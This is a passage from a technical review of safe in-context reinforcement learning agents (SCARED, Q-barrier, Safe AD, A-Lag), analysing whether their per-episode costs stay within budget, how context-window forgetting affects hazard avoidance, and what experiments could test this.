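| What it needs | Cost critics trained with the policy in a simulator | A cost head trained on stored histories, and the actual cost of each finished episode | A model of the next state, and data in which safe behaviour is common |
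| When it begins to act | At the first action | In the second episode, if the first exceeded the budget | Before the first action |

These differences matter most for hazards that take several steps to reach. Suppose a robot is speeding towards a hazard and can no longer stop once it is within a metre. If Q-barrier's critics have learned to predict the collision, it can make accelerating less likely while there is still time to stop. A-Lag's cost head predicts no cost until the robot is one step away, when every action may lead to a collision. A-Lag has an advantage when Q-barrier's critics would be wrong, because its multiplier responds to costs that actually occurred. Q-barrier gets comparable feedback only through the context, so a critic that underestimates cost may keep doing so in every episode.

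Q-barrier, like SCARED, can be used only where a simulator is available for training, whereas A-Lag can learn from stored histories alone. Kwon and colleagues have not tested both corrections on the same network, so the corrections' published costs mainly reflect the agents they were added to. In CarGoal, Q-barrier's mean cost was 2.37 from the second episode on, and A-Lag's was 11.80 over all episodes. Q-barrier's cost was about 20% below SCARED's, and A-Lag's was about 20% below Safe AD's, but Safe AD's cost was already five times SCARED's.

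## Whether cost stays within budget from episode to episode

An average over a whole deployment hides the order in which the costs occurred. Plots of cost against episode number show that order, and most published plots slope downwards, but a downward slope does not establish that an agent is safe. Suppose the budget is 5 per episode. An agent whose five episodes cost 12, 9, 7, 6 and 6 improves but is over budget every time, while one that costs 4 in every episode never improves and is always within budget. Costs of 4, 1, 1, 7 and 9 fall at first, then exceed the budget in the last two episodes. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the first episodes were within budget, whether cost falls as the record grows, and whether it then stays low.

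Moeini and colleagues would like cost to decrease from episode to episode, ideally to below the user's threshold. Their formal every-episode limit doesn't require a decrease, so an agent may use its full budget in every episode if that earns more reward. A decrease is useful mainly as a sign that the agent is learning from its record.

### The first episodes

The best evidence on early cost comes from SCARED, because of an incidental property of the measure that Moeini and colleagues chose. They plotted the highest episode cost in each deployment, and the first episode can't cost more than the highest one:

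$$\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_1)] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k G_c(\tau_k)\big].$$

In all five environments, the average maximum was within the budget at nearly all the budgets tested, so the average cost of the first episode was too. These averages cover many test tasks, so SCARED may still have exceeded the budget in the first episode on some of them.

The evidence is less favourable for the distilled agents. A-Lag's multiplier starts at zero, so the first episode runs with no penalty and A-Lag's correction cannot affect it. In November, Kwon and colleagues found that A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost both dropped after the first episode in every environment.

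The tasks make some early cost hard to avoid. In HalfCheetah and Ant, an agent can find the speed limit only by exceeding it, and the scripted teacher does this on purpose when its budget allows. The teacher starts at about 1 m/s and speeds up gradually, so its first episode should be among its slowest. But the HalfCheetah networks' return is high in the first episode and then falls along with their cost, which suggests that they start fast and slow down.

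The return-to-go (RTG) input may be responsible. In training, the RTG in a first episode was the modest return that the teacher collected while searching. At deployment, the program draws the RTG from a range based on the teacher's best episodes and uses it from the start. The network therefore begins with an empty record and a target that mostly appeared in later, faster episodes during training. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple test would set a low RTG for the first episode only and check whether the early cost disappears.

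In two environments, PointGoal and CarGoal, Q-barrier incurs more cost than SCARED at first. It incurs less from the third episode onward in PointGoal and from the second in CarGoal.

| Environment | Period compared | SCARED's mean cost | Q-barrier's mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | from episode 3 | 4.0 | 2.99 |
| CarGoal | from episode 2 | 2.95 | 2.37 |

These averages leave out the episodes in which Q-barrier did worse. Over whole deployments, its mean cost was only 2.1% lower than SCARED's in PointGoal and 1.0% lower in CarGoal, so higher costs in the opening episodes must have offset almost all of the later reductions. With 15 episodes per deployment, this implies about 12 extra units of cost over the first two PointGoal episodes and 7 or 8 in the first CarGoal episode. These estimates are rough because they combine two sets of results.

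Those early episodes probably stayed within the average budget of 30, but they may have exceeded 10, the lowest budget tested. Kwon and colleagues point out that the higher early cost came with a higher early return. That is a reasonable trade under their average limit, which lets low-cost later episodes offset high-cost early ones. The every-episode limit would not allow this offset.

### Whether cost falls as the record grows

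SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. None of the other methods that Moeini and colleagues tested did this, including the two that updated their weights on the test task. The two changes together matter more than the fall in cost alone, because an agent can always reduce its cost by doing less.

In DarkRoom, Q-barrier's return also rose as its cost fell. In one test by Kwon and colleagues, return rose from 0.751 in the tenth episode to 0.980 in the fiftieth, while cost fell from 2.38 to 0.62. Learning was still far from complete after ten episodes, the full length of a deployment in HalfCheetah and Ant. In CarGoal, Q-barrier passed a 90% success rate by the fifth episode, about two episodes before SCARED.

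The original Safe AD, trained on PPO-Lagrangian histories, improved on both measures only in DarkRoom. Its cost there stayed higher than the newer Safe AD's until the last few of the 50 episodes, though the two agents had different test tasks. In Ant, it did worse on both measures as it gained experience.

CarGoal shows why the slope and the level of a cost curve need separate checks. The original Safe AD's cost curve didn't fall there and the newer Safe AD's did, yet in a later evaluation the original's cost was far lower. The original agent reached the goal about one time in twenty, and its cost was most likely low and flat because the robot seldom got far.

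With teacher data, Safe AD improves on both measures in DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal. In the running tasks, by contrast, the cost drops sharply after a single episode, probably because crossing the speed limit once gives the agent most of the information it needs.

In HalfCheetah, return fell along with cost. Kwon and colleagues report the average return over all ten episodes and over the last three, which is enough to calculate the average for the first seven.

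| Agent in HalfCheetah | Return, episodes 1 to 7 | Return, episodes 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AD | 258 | 207 |
| A-Lag | 253 | 219 |

Safe AD's return fell by about a fifth and A-Lag's by about a seventh. Safe AD has no multiplier, so a growing penalty can't be the only reason for the decline. A-Lag's return also fell over the episodes in Ant.

Holding A-Lag's multiplier at zero shows how much the multiplier contributes to its improvement. A-Lag follows the same policy in the first episode either way, so apart from chance, any difference between the two average violation rates must arise in later episodes. Averaged over those later episodes, the multiplier lowered the violation rate by about 3 percentage points in DarkRoom, HalfCheetah and Ant, by 4 in CarGoal and by 0.2 in PointGoal. If the violation rate drops by more than that after the first episode, the growing record must account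 for the rest.

### Whether cost stays low

A drop after the first episode would be reassuring if nearly all violations happened there. They don't, and the average violation rates are enough to show it. Suppose that every single first episode went over budget. With an average violation rate $v$ over $K$ episodes, the rate in the remaining episodes would still be at least

$$\frac{Kv - 1}{K - 1}.$$

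For A-Lag in Ant, $v$ is 0.184 and $K$ is 10, which gives $0.84/9$, or about 9%. The table shows the same calculation for both distilled agents.

| Environment | Safe AD, all episodes | Safe AD, later episodes, at least | A-Lag, all episodes | A-Lag, later episodes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 22.9% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| PointGoal | 13.9% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| CarGoal | 20.7% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 12.0% |
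| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 2.6% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Ant | 35.6% | 28.4% | 18.4% | 9.3% |

If the first episode was the worst, the true rate for the later ones lies between the two figures for each agent. In DarkRoom that range is narrow, so A-Lag must exceed its budget in about one later episode in six, even with up to 49 earlier attempts on record. HalfCheetah is the only task where Safe AD's violations could come mostly from the first episode. Some persistent violations are expected in the running tasks, because about one deployment in fifteen has a budget below 1, which even a small cost can exceed.

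Safe AD in Ant is the clearest case of cost control that does not last. Its violation rate drops in the second episode and then climbs again over the remaining eight, so a two-episode evaluation would have judged it a success. A-Lag's violation rate in Ant stays low after its initial drop, but its average overshoot is about twice Safe AD's, so its remaining violations are more serious.

The evidence on SCARED and Q-barrier is more encouraging within the usual length of a deployment. SCARED's maximum cost is useful here again because a rise above the budget would have increased it whether the rise came early or late. At the twentieth episode of a longer run, Q-barrier's cost was 1.74 in PointGoal and 1.45 in CarGoal, below its earlier averages, and it still reached the goal in 64% and 91% of attempts. Neither result held when the run went far beyond the length of the training sequences.

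### Explanations for a falling cost

In DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal, a fall in cost does not necessarily mean that the agent has learned where the hazards are, because cost would fall even if it remembered only the goal. In the first version of DarkRoom, obstacles fill 31% of the grid. An agent that wandered for 30 steps and hit obstacles at that rate would incur a cost of about 9. Once it knew where the goal was, it could walk there in six steps and end the episode. At the same rate of hitting obstacles, its cost would be about 2, a fall of 80%.

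The two explanations predict different rates of repeat collisions. An agent that remembers hazards should seldom hit the same obstacle twice unless going through it is worth the cost, whereas one that remembers only the goal may hit it in every episode by repeating the same route. Counting collisions with obstacles already in the record would distinguish the explanations, as would reporting cost per step alongside cost per episode. A more direct check, using the kind of counterfactual test that Run and Ding propose, would be to delete one collision from the context, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent becomes more likely to enter that cell.

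The agent may also have become too cautious. After a high-cost episode, it might wait more, move less or run slowly, depending on the task. Low cost can therefore be misleading. In DarkRoom, the Constrained Decision Transformer has lower excess cost than both Safe AD and A-Lag in most of the later episodes, but it almost never finds the goal. Excessive caution would show up as a falling success rate or more time spent standing still. It is unlikely to explain SCARED's overall trend, because SCARED's return rises, though SCARED could still be too cautious at small budgets.

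In the running tasks, return alone can't show whether an agent has learned the hidden speed limit or slows down whatever the limit is, because respecting a low limit also reduces return. In test tasks with a high limit, an agent that has learned it should keep its speed or run faster. Plotting each agent's speed against the limit of its task, separately for early and late episodes, would distinguish the two explanations. The published curves average over all the limits, so the decline in HalfCheetah fits either one.

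A-Lag could also incur less cost because its penalty has grown. On training tasks, its average multiplier peaked at 25 to 46% of the maximum, within the first three episodes in the navigation and running environments and at around the tenth in DarkRoom. An episode-by-episode comparison with a run that holds the multiplier at zero, but could use the same tasks, budgets and random draws, would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the record.

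### Explanations for a rising cost

Cost or violations rise in two cases in Ant, probably for different reasons. The newer Safe AD may be imitating a teacher that takes more risk in later episodes. The Ant teacher spends much of its first episode searching for the speed limit. Once it has found the limit, it deliberately runs slightly too fast for as long as its budget covers the cost. A network that copied this a little inaccurately would often exceed its budget by a small amount, as Safe AD does in Ant.

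Checking the teacher's own histories could test this. If their cost and violation rate also climb after the second episode, imitation is a good explanation. If they stay flat, the problem comes from the network. One reason to doubt imitation is that A-Lag's network learned from the same histories, yet even with its multiplier at zero it went over budget in Ant much less often than Safe AD. Imitation should have affected both networks about equally, so chance in training may explain much of the difference.

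In Ant, the original Safe AD's reward fell as its cost rose, so the robot was more likely losing control than becoming bolder. A bolder robot would run faster and get more reward. An imitator's mistakes go into its context, which then looks less and less like the histories it trained on, and this can lead to further mistakes. One could test for this by giving the network a recorded PPO-Lagrangian history of the same length as its own and letting it continue from there. If it runs well after the recorded history and badly after its own, its accumulated mistakes are the likely cause.

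A-Lag can also go over budget again because its multiplier falls after low-cost episodes. In Ant, each unit of cost above or below the budget raises or lowers the multiplier by a fifteenth of its maximum. On a budget of 5, an episode that costs 20 raises it from zero to its maximum. If the next episodes cost 1 each, it falls to 73%, 47% and 20% of the maximum and reaches zero after the fourth. The agent then acts as it did before the high-cost episode, except for what it has learned from its record. At a budget of 15, a single episode without cost removes the penalty entirely, whereas at a budget of zero the multiplier can never fall.

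Kwon and colleagues report that the average multiplier declines slowly after its peak. Multipliers in individual deployments could still swing rapidly, since some may rise while others fall, leaving the average smooth. If relaxation causes violations, they should cluster in episodes that begin with a low multiplier after an earlier violation. A second test would be to run a version of A-Lag whose multiplier can rise but not fall. The low violation rate in Ant after the first episode is some evidence that relapses are uncommon there.

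### How strong the evidence is

These deployments last only 50 episodes in DarkRoom, 15 or 20 in PointGoal and CarGoal, and 10 in the main tests of HalfCheetah and Ant. Ten episodes are enough to show a sharp initial drop, but they are weak evidence of what an agent would do over hundreds. If relapses are independent and happen in one episode in 20 on average, about 60% of ten-episode deployments would contain none.

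Averaging over tasks and budgets also smooths the curves. Each point on the November curves for Ant combines 1,350 episodes, from 30 tasks, 15 deployments per task and three trained networks. A violation rate of 20% at episode 8 doesn't show whether the same deployments violate the budget every time. If they do, a few trial episodes would show a user whether the agent could be trusted with that task. The experiments already produce the data needed to track which deployments violate the budget repeatedly.

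Three networks are a small sample for judging a trend. The shaded bands on the November curves cover two standard errors over deployments, so three networks tested many times can give narrow bands even if a fourth would behave differently. One poorly trained network could produce the whole rebound in Ant. If it went from violating 30% of the time to 90% while the other two didn't change, the average would climb by 20 percentage points. Comparisons between methods also vary across training runs. A-Lag's mean cost was below Safe AD's in all three paired training runs in CarGoal and Ant, but in only two of the three in each of the other environments. The bands in the two earlier papers likewise describe variation between test tasks, not how much retraining the networks would change the curves.

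The tasks, including obstacle positions and speed limits, also stay the same throughout each deployment, so old records remain correct. This favours every method that relies on its context. If the speed limit dropped from 4 m/s to 2 m/s after episode 5, the record would contain five episodes of evidence that 3.5 m/s incurs no cost. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some idea of how much changing conditions can matter, although it tests ordinary agents in a driving simulation. The collision rate rose from 0.056 under constant conditions to 0.191 under frequent switches for DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and from 0.054 to 0.166 for PPO. Agents with added safety constraints based on forecasts of the conditions stayed close to zero, so the increase is avoidable, but none of the three papers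 on safe ICRL tests its agents under changing conditions.

No independent replication or published criticism of these curves seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Moeini's master's thesis, *Test-Time Exploration With Safety Constraints* (2025), has nearly the same abstract as the SCARED paper and was written by that paper's first author, so it isn't a separate confirmation. The closest to a replication is the May 2026 comparison, in which Kwon and colleagues retrained and retested SCARED with changed settings, but all four of them had also worked on the original. The code for SCARED and Q-barrier is public, so outside researchers could use it to check the results. Most of the measurements suggested above would need only new logging and more test runs with the existing methods.

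## What happens when the context is full or longer than in training

The deployments in the last section stopped after 10 to 50 episodes, but a working robot would keep running. Its record would eventually outgrow the window, which is the largest number of recent steps the network can read at once. Each new step then pushes out the oldest one. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a rolling window and notes that the agent cannot use the discarded information later. This is worrying for a safety limit when the agent touched a hazard once, early on, and has avoided it since, because the window eventually drops the only record of that contact.

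### How many episodes fit in the window

The distilled agents fill their windows well within a standard deployment.

| Agent | Environment | Window (steps) | Longest deployment (steps) | Full-length episodes in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AD and A-Lag, November 2026 | DarkRoom | 100 | 50 × 30 = 1,500 | 3.3 |
| Safe AD and A-Lag, November 2026 | PointGoal, CarGoal | 500 | 20 × 75 = 1,500 | 6.7 |
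| Safe AD and A-Lag, November 2026 | HalfCheetah, Ant | 400 | 10 × 200 = 2,000 | 2 |
| SCARED | DarkRoom | 1,500 | 50 × 30 = 1,500 | 50 |
| SCARED | PointGoal, CarGoal | 1,500 | 20 × 75 = 1,500 | 20 |

SCARED's window holds the whole deployment in the running tasks too. Safe AD's window in DarkRoom is full by the fourth episode, and it holds about 7% of a full deployment. The navigation figures are minimums because an episode ends early if the robot reaches the goal. The teacher's navigation episodes averaged about 39 steps, so a 500-step window would hold about 13 of them. But Safe AD reaches the PointGoal goal in only about one in six late episodes, so its window usually holds closer to seven.

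The windows may be short partly because longer ones take more computation. Safe AD uses four positions per step, so a 1,500-step window would take 6,000 positions instead of 400. Standard attention compares each position with all earlier ones, so the longer window would require about 225 times as many comparisons. SCARED needs only 1,500 positions for the same 1,500 steps.

The original Safe AD used a window of 100 steps in DarkRoom and 200 elsewhere. The newer version got better results in CarGoal with a window two and a half times as long, so the two versions differed there in window length as well as in teacher. In DarkRoom, results improved even though the window stayed at 100 steps.

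### A hazard touched once

Suppose an obstacle lies two steps from the start, on the shortest route to the goal, and an agent avoids it only while the collision is still in its context window. With Safe AD's 100-step window in DarkRoom, the agent hits the obstacle in episode 1 and avoids it in episodes 2 to 4. By the same point in episode 5, the collision is 120 steps old and has dropped out of the window, so the agent hits the obstacle again. Over 50 episodes it collides 13 times instead of once. The same kind of agent would hit a hazard again about every seventh episode in navigation, and would exceed the speed limit again every second or third episode in the running tasks. One collision per episode is within a budget of 5, so this could continue for a whole deployment without raising the violation rate. It becomes a violation when the budget is very small or when collisions with several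 hazards drop out of the window at once.

A real agent may do better because it can copy its own recent path, and the detour stays in the window as long as the agent keeps taking it. This protects the agent only while it stays on that path. If a random action takes it off the path, nothing in its context indicates that the obstacle is there.

Goals don't have this problem, because every successful episode puts the goal's position back into the window. A hazard's position comes back only if the agent hits the hazard again, so the better an agent is at avoiding a hazard, the sooner it loses the evidence that the hazard exists. This also explains how Safe AD's average return in DarkRoom can keep rising for much longer than its window lasts. Each episode is another chance to find the goal, and once the agent has found it, every visit renews the evidence. A return curve that rises over 50 episodes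 therefore doesn't show that the agent has a long memory.

The scripted teacher in Kwon and colleagues' November 2026 paper has no context window and remembers where it has been and where it has incurred a cost across all $K$ episodes. They checked what the teacher uses by replaying the logged observations, not the shorter windows that the network reads, so the network can link a change in the teacher's behaviour to its cause only while that cause is still in the window. For example, the teacher may avoid a move in episode 30 because of a collision in episode 2. The network has to predict this from the last three episodes, which contain nothing that explains it.

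In the running tasks, a window without any cost may resemble part of the teacher's search for the speed limit, so the network may speed up again even if the agent found the limit several episodes ago. This could contribute to Safe AD's rebound in Ant after the second episode. The timing fits, because the first episode leaves the window during the third. But HalfCheetah has the same window, and Kwon and colleagues report no such rebound there, or for A-Lag in Ant, so forgetting is at most part of the cause. Recording whether the window still contained a cost at the start of each violation would help show whether forgetting contributes.

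None of this affects the budget, because the program restates it at every step. Every window in the table is also longer than one episode, so the costs of the current episode stay in context until it ends. Late in a deployment, a Safe AD agent therefore still has its exact budget in context, but may no longer have the information about where it would incur costs.

A-Lag also keeps some information outside the window, because even after an episode has dropped out, the multiplier still reflects how far it went over budget. On the DarkRoom training tasks, the multiplier's average peaked when the first five or six episodes had already dropped out. But the multiplier is a single number, so it can make the agent more cautious in general and can't indicate which cell to avoid.

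### Context-length ablations

Moeini and colleagues varied the context window of their two agents in DarkRoom. SCARED, tested with windows of 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps, did better with longer windows and poorly with the shortest. Safe AD, tested with windows of 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, did worse as the window grew. They conclude that long-term credit assignment (working out which earlier events led to a later outcome) is harder when an agent learns from a fixed dataset than when it can act in the environment.

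The SCARED half of this claim is plausible, but the 3,000-step window adds little evidence. A deployment of 50 episodes has at most 1,500 steps, so a 1,500-step window already holds all of it, and any difference between the two settings must come from training or chance. The comparison with a 150-step window, which holds five full-length episodes, is more informative. SCARED's training credits an early discovery with reward collected many episodes later, which encourages the network to use old information, and a 150-step window removes most of that information.

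For Safe AD the explanation is less convincing. Its imitation loss only trains the network to predict the next logged action, so it assigns no credit for rewards. Learning from a fixed dataset also evidently doesn't make long windows harmful in general, since other models trained on stored histories have benefited from them. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a model with a 400-step window scored higher than one with a 200-step window on both grid-crossing tasks tested. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* reports that a distilled model's predictions of observations and rewards on unseen robot-arm tasks became more accurate as its context grew towards 1,000 steps.

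A shortage of data would explain the Safe AD result at least as well. A PPO-Lagrangian history of 50,000 steps divides into 500 separate windows of 100 steps but only 50 windows of 1,000 steps, and the original Safe AD had eight training tasks. A network can easily memorise accidental patterns when it has few long examples. Moeini and colleagues also used a smaller network for this ablation than for their main results, and smaller networks may have more trouble with long inputs.

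The November histories would allow a better test of longer windows. Each DarkRoom model trained on 9,888 histories of 1,500 steps, so there would be nearly 10,000 separate examples even if each window covered a whole deployment. If Safe AD improved with longer windows on those histories, the earlier result was probably due to the old data. If it still got worse, the credit assignment explanation, or a similar one, would be more plausible.

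Ablations of context length are hard to interpret because changing the window also changes the training. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026), which studies small networks that learn Q-learning in context, notes that its 80-step models saw 80 times as many transitions per task as its one-step models. Even with this additional data, longer windows did not always improve control. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that 20 transitions generally worked best among lengths from 10 to 40, and attributes the decline at greater lengths to transitions too far from the current state to be relevant. However, its context is a set of transitions near the current state rather than a multi-episode record.

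### Deployments longer than the training sequences

A network may also fail on a record longer than any it saw in training, even if every step still fits in its context window. Kwon and colleagues tested this for Q-barrier in their May 2026 paper. They trained one DarkRoom model on sequences of 300 steps, about ten episodes, and another on sequences of 1,500 steps. They ran both for 50 episodes with a 1,500-step window.

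| Training sequence | Return, episode 10 | Cost, episode 10 | Return, episode 50 | Cost, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 1.15 | 0.532 | 4.66 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 2.38 | 0.980 | 0.62 |

At the tenth episode, the model trained on short sequences was better, with half the cost of the other model. This may be because it trained only on the first ten episodes. By the fiftieth episode its cost had quadrupled, although it had five times as much experience to draw on. Someone who evaluated the models only up to episode 10 would have chosen the wrong one for long use.

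Limiting the context window to the training length seems the obvious remedy. Kwon and colleagues did not try a 300-step window on the short-sequence model, but they ran a comparable test in navigation. They trained the PointGoal and CarGoal networks on 1,500-step sequences, about 20 full-length episodes, then ran them for 100 episodes with the window held at 1,500 steps.

| Environment | Episode | Success rate | Mean cost |
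|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 20 | 64.2% | 1.74 |
| PointGoal | 100 | 33.9% | 11.55 |
| CarGoal | 20 | 91.1% | 1.45 |
| CarGoal | 50 | 3.9% | 0.20 |
| CarGoal | 100 | 4.5% | 2.34 |

In PointGoal, the success rate roughly halved and the mean cost rose more than sixfold, exceeding the lowest budget used in the other tests. In CarGoal, the robot had almost stopped reaching the goal by episode 50, when its cost was lowest. A user who monitored only the cost would have seen an improvement.

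Lost evidence can't fully explain the collapse in CarGoal. A new Q-barrier agent with an empty context passes a 90% success rate by its fifth episode, so the agent at episode 50 was doing far worse than one that starts with no evidence. Its context must have been making its performance worse. One likely reason is that the training sequences covered whole deployments, whereas a rolling window eventually starts partway through a deployment and contains none of the original search. Failures could then lead to more failures, because each failed episode pushes an older success out of the window.

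Q-barrier's check on actions did not prevent the rise in PointGoal. Its cost critics use the output of the same encoder as the policy, so an unfamiliar context can distort both the choice of actions and the estimate of their cost at once. A check meant to catch the policy's mistakes would be more dependable if it didn't rely on the same encoder output.

Safe AD should be less exposed to this failure. Its training windows come from anywhere in a history, so a window that begins partway through a deployment resembles those it was trained on. It loses information about early hazards much sooner than SCARED or Q-barrier, but it may stay stable for longer. Nobody has tested this in a deployment longer than the training histories.

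A user could also clear the context every 20 episodes. A CarGoal agent would then probably recover within a few episodes, but it would have to explore from scratch and incur the early costs each time. Twenty extra incidents over a year may be tolerable if they are scrapes against a wall, but not if they are collisions with people.

### Other in-context learners and changing tasks

Navigation performance does not always decline in longer contexts. *Memo* (2025) trained simulated robots to navigate to objects and then extended their training context from about 4,000 to 16,384 tokens. A transformer that reads its full context kept its performance to at least twice that length. The Memo network, which periodically summarises its experience into a few memory tokens, reached a higher success rate, but its performance declined slightly beyond 1.5 times its training length. *Scaling In-Context Online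 Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) allowed language-model agents only three episodes per game so that the complete history would fit in a window of 32,768 tokens.

Summaries save space but carry a safety risk. Run and Ding warn that compression can erase the rare evidence that matters most, and a hazard touched only once is a rare event. The scripted teacher avoids this problem by keeping a permanent map of where it has incurred a cost. A deployed agent could store a similar list outside its context window and load it back into context when it nears a listed place. This would be simple in DarkRoom but harder for a robot whose hazards don't have fixed positions.

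When the task changes, forgetting can help. If the speed limit falls halfway through a deployment, Safe AD loses its evidence about the old limit after two episodes, while SCARED keeps it in the window until the end. Run and Ding call it "context inertia" when an agent is late to change its behaviour because a long old record outweighs new evidence. They call the opposite fault over-forgetting, where the agent discards information that becomes useful again. A single comparison of window lengths can't distinguish the two, so they recommend testing each memory method on one case where the agent should drop old evidence and another where it should recover it. They also suggest testing changes in safety costs.

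Theory suggests that transformers can learn to handle changing conditions. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* proves that they can approximate strategies designed for changing environments and achieve nearly optimal dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with a policy that always suits the current conditions. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin et al., 2026) shows that a gated form of attention can learn to favour recent inputs when the relationship it must predict drifts over time. The paper studies regression, with no actions or rewards.

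None of these results measures cost against a budget, so they are only indirect evidence about safety limits. An agent that has forgotten a hazard can drive through it and still maintain its success rate.

Favoring recent evidence is also a doubtful rule for hazards. An agent that keeps avoiding a place after the hazard has moved away loses a little reward, but an agent that relies on an old record that a place is safe incurs a cost if a hazard has since moved there. An agent with a cost limit should therefore keep evidence of harm longer than evidence of safety, but a rolling window discards both at the same rate.

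### A test for forgetting

The 100-episode runs come closest to a test of long-term safety, but their published results include only mean return and cost, not violation rates or which hazards the robot touched again. A more decisive experiment could run DarkRoom for 500 episodes per deployment, ten times the usual number, with the budget fixed at 5. The evaluator would place an obstacle on the shortest route to the goal and select the deployments in which the agent hits it early and then avoids it. Once the collision has left the context window, which takes about four episodes for Safe AD and at least 50 for SCARED, the evaluator would block the agent's usual detour with a new obstacle, giving it a reason to try the original route again.

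The main measurement would compare how often the agent enters the old hazard with how often it enters an obstacle in the same place that it has never touched. If the two rates are equal, the agent has forgotten the hazard. The evaluator could then copy the original collision back into the context and check whether the agent avoids the cell again. A third group of agents, whose contexts are cleared every 50 episodes, would show how much of any decline comes from an unfamiliar record rather than missing evidence. The comparison should include SCARED, Q-barrier, Safe AD and A-Lag on the same tasks.

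The evaluator should report the violation rate for every episode. The November DarkRoom tests ran 480 deployments per network. With that many independent deployments, a 10% violation rate in one episode would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a doubling from 5%. The test would also need several separately trained networks.
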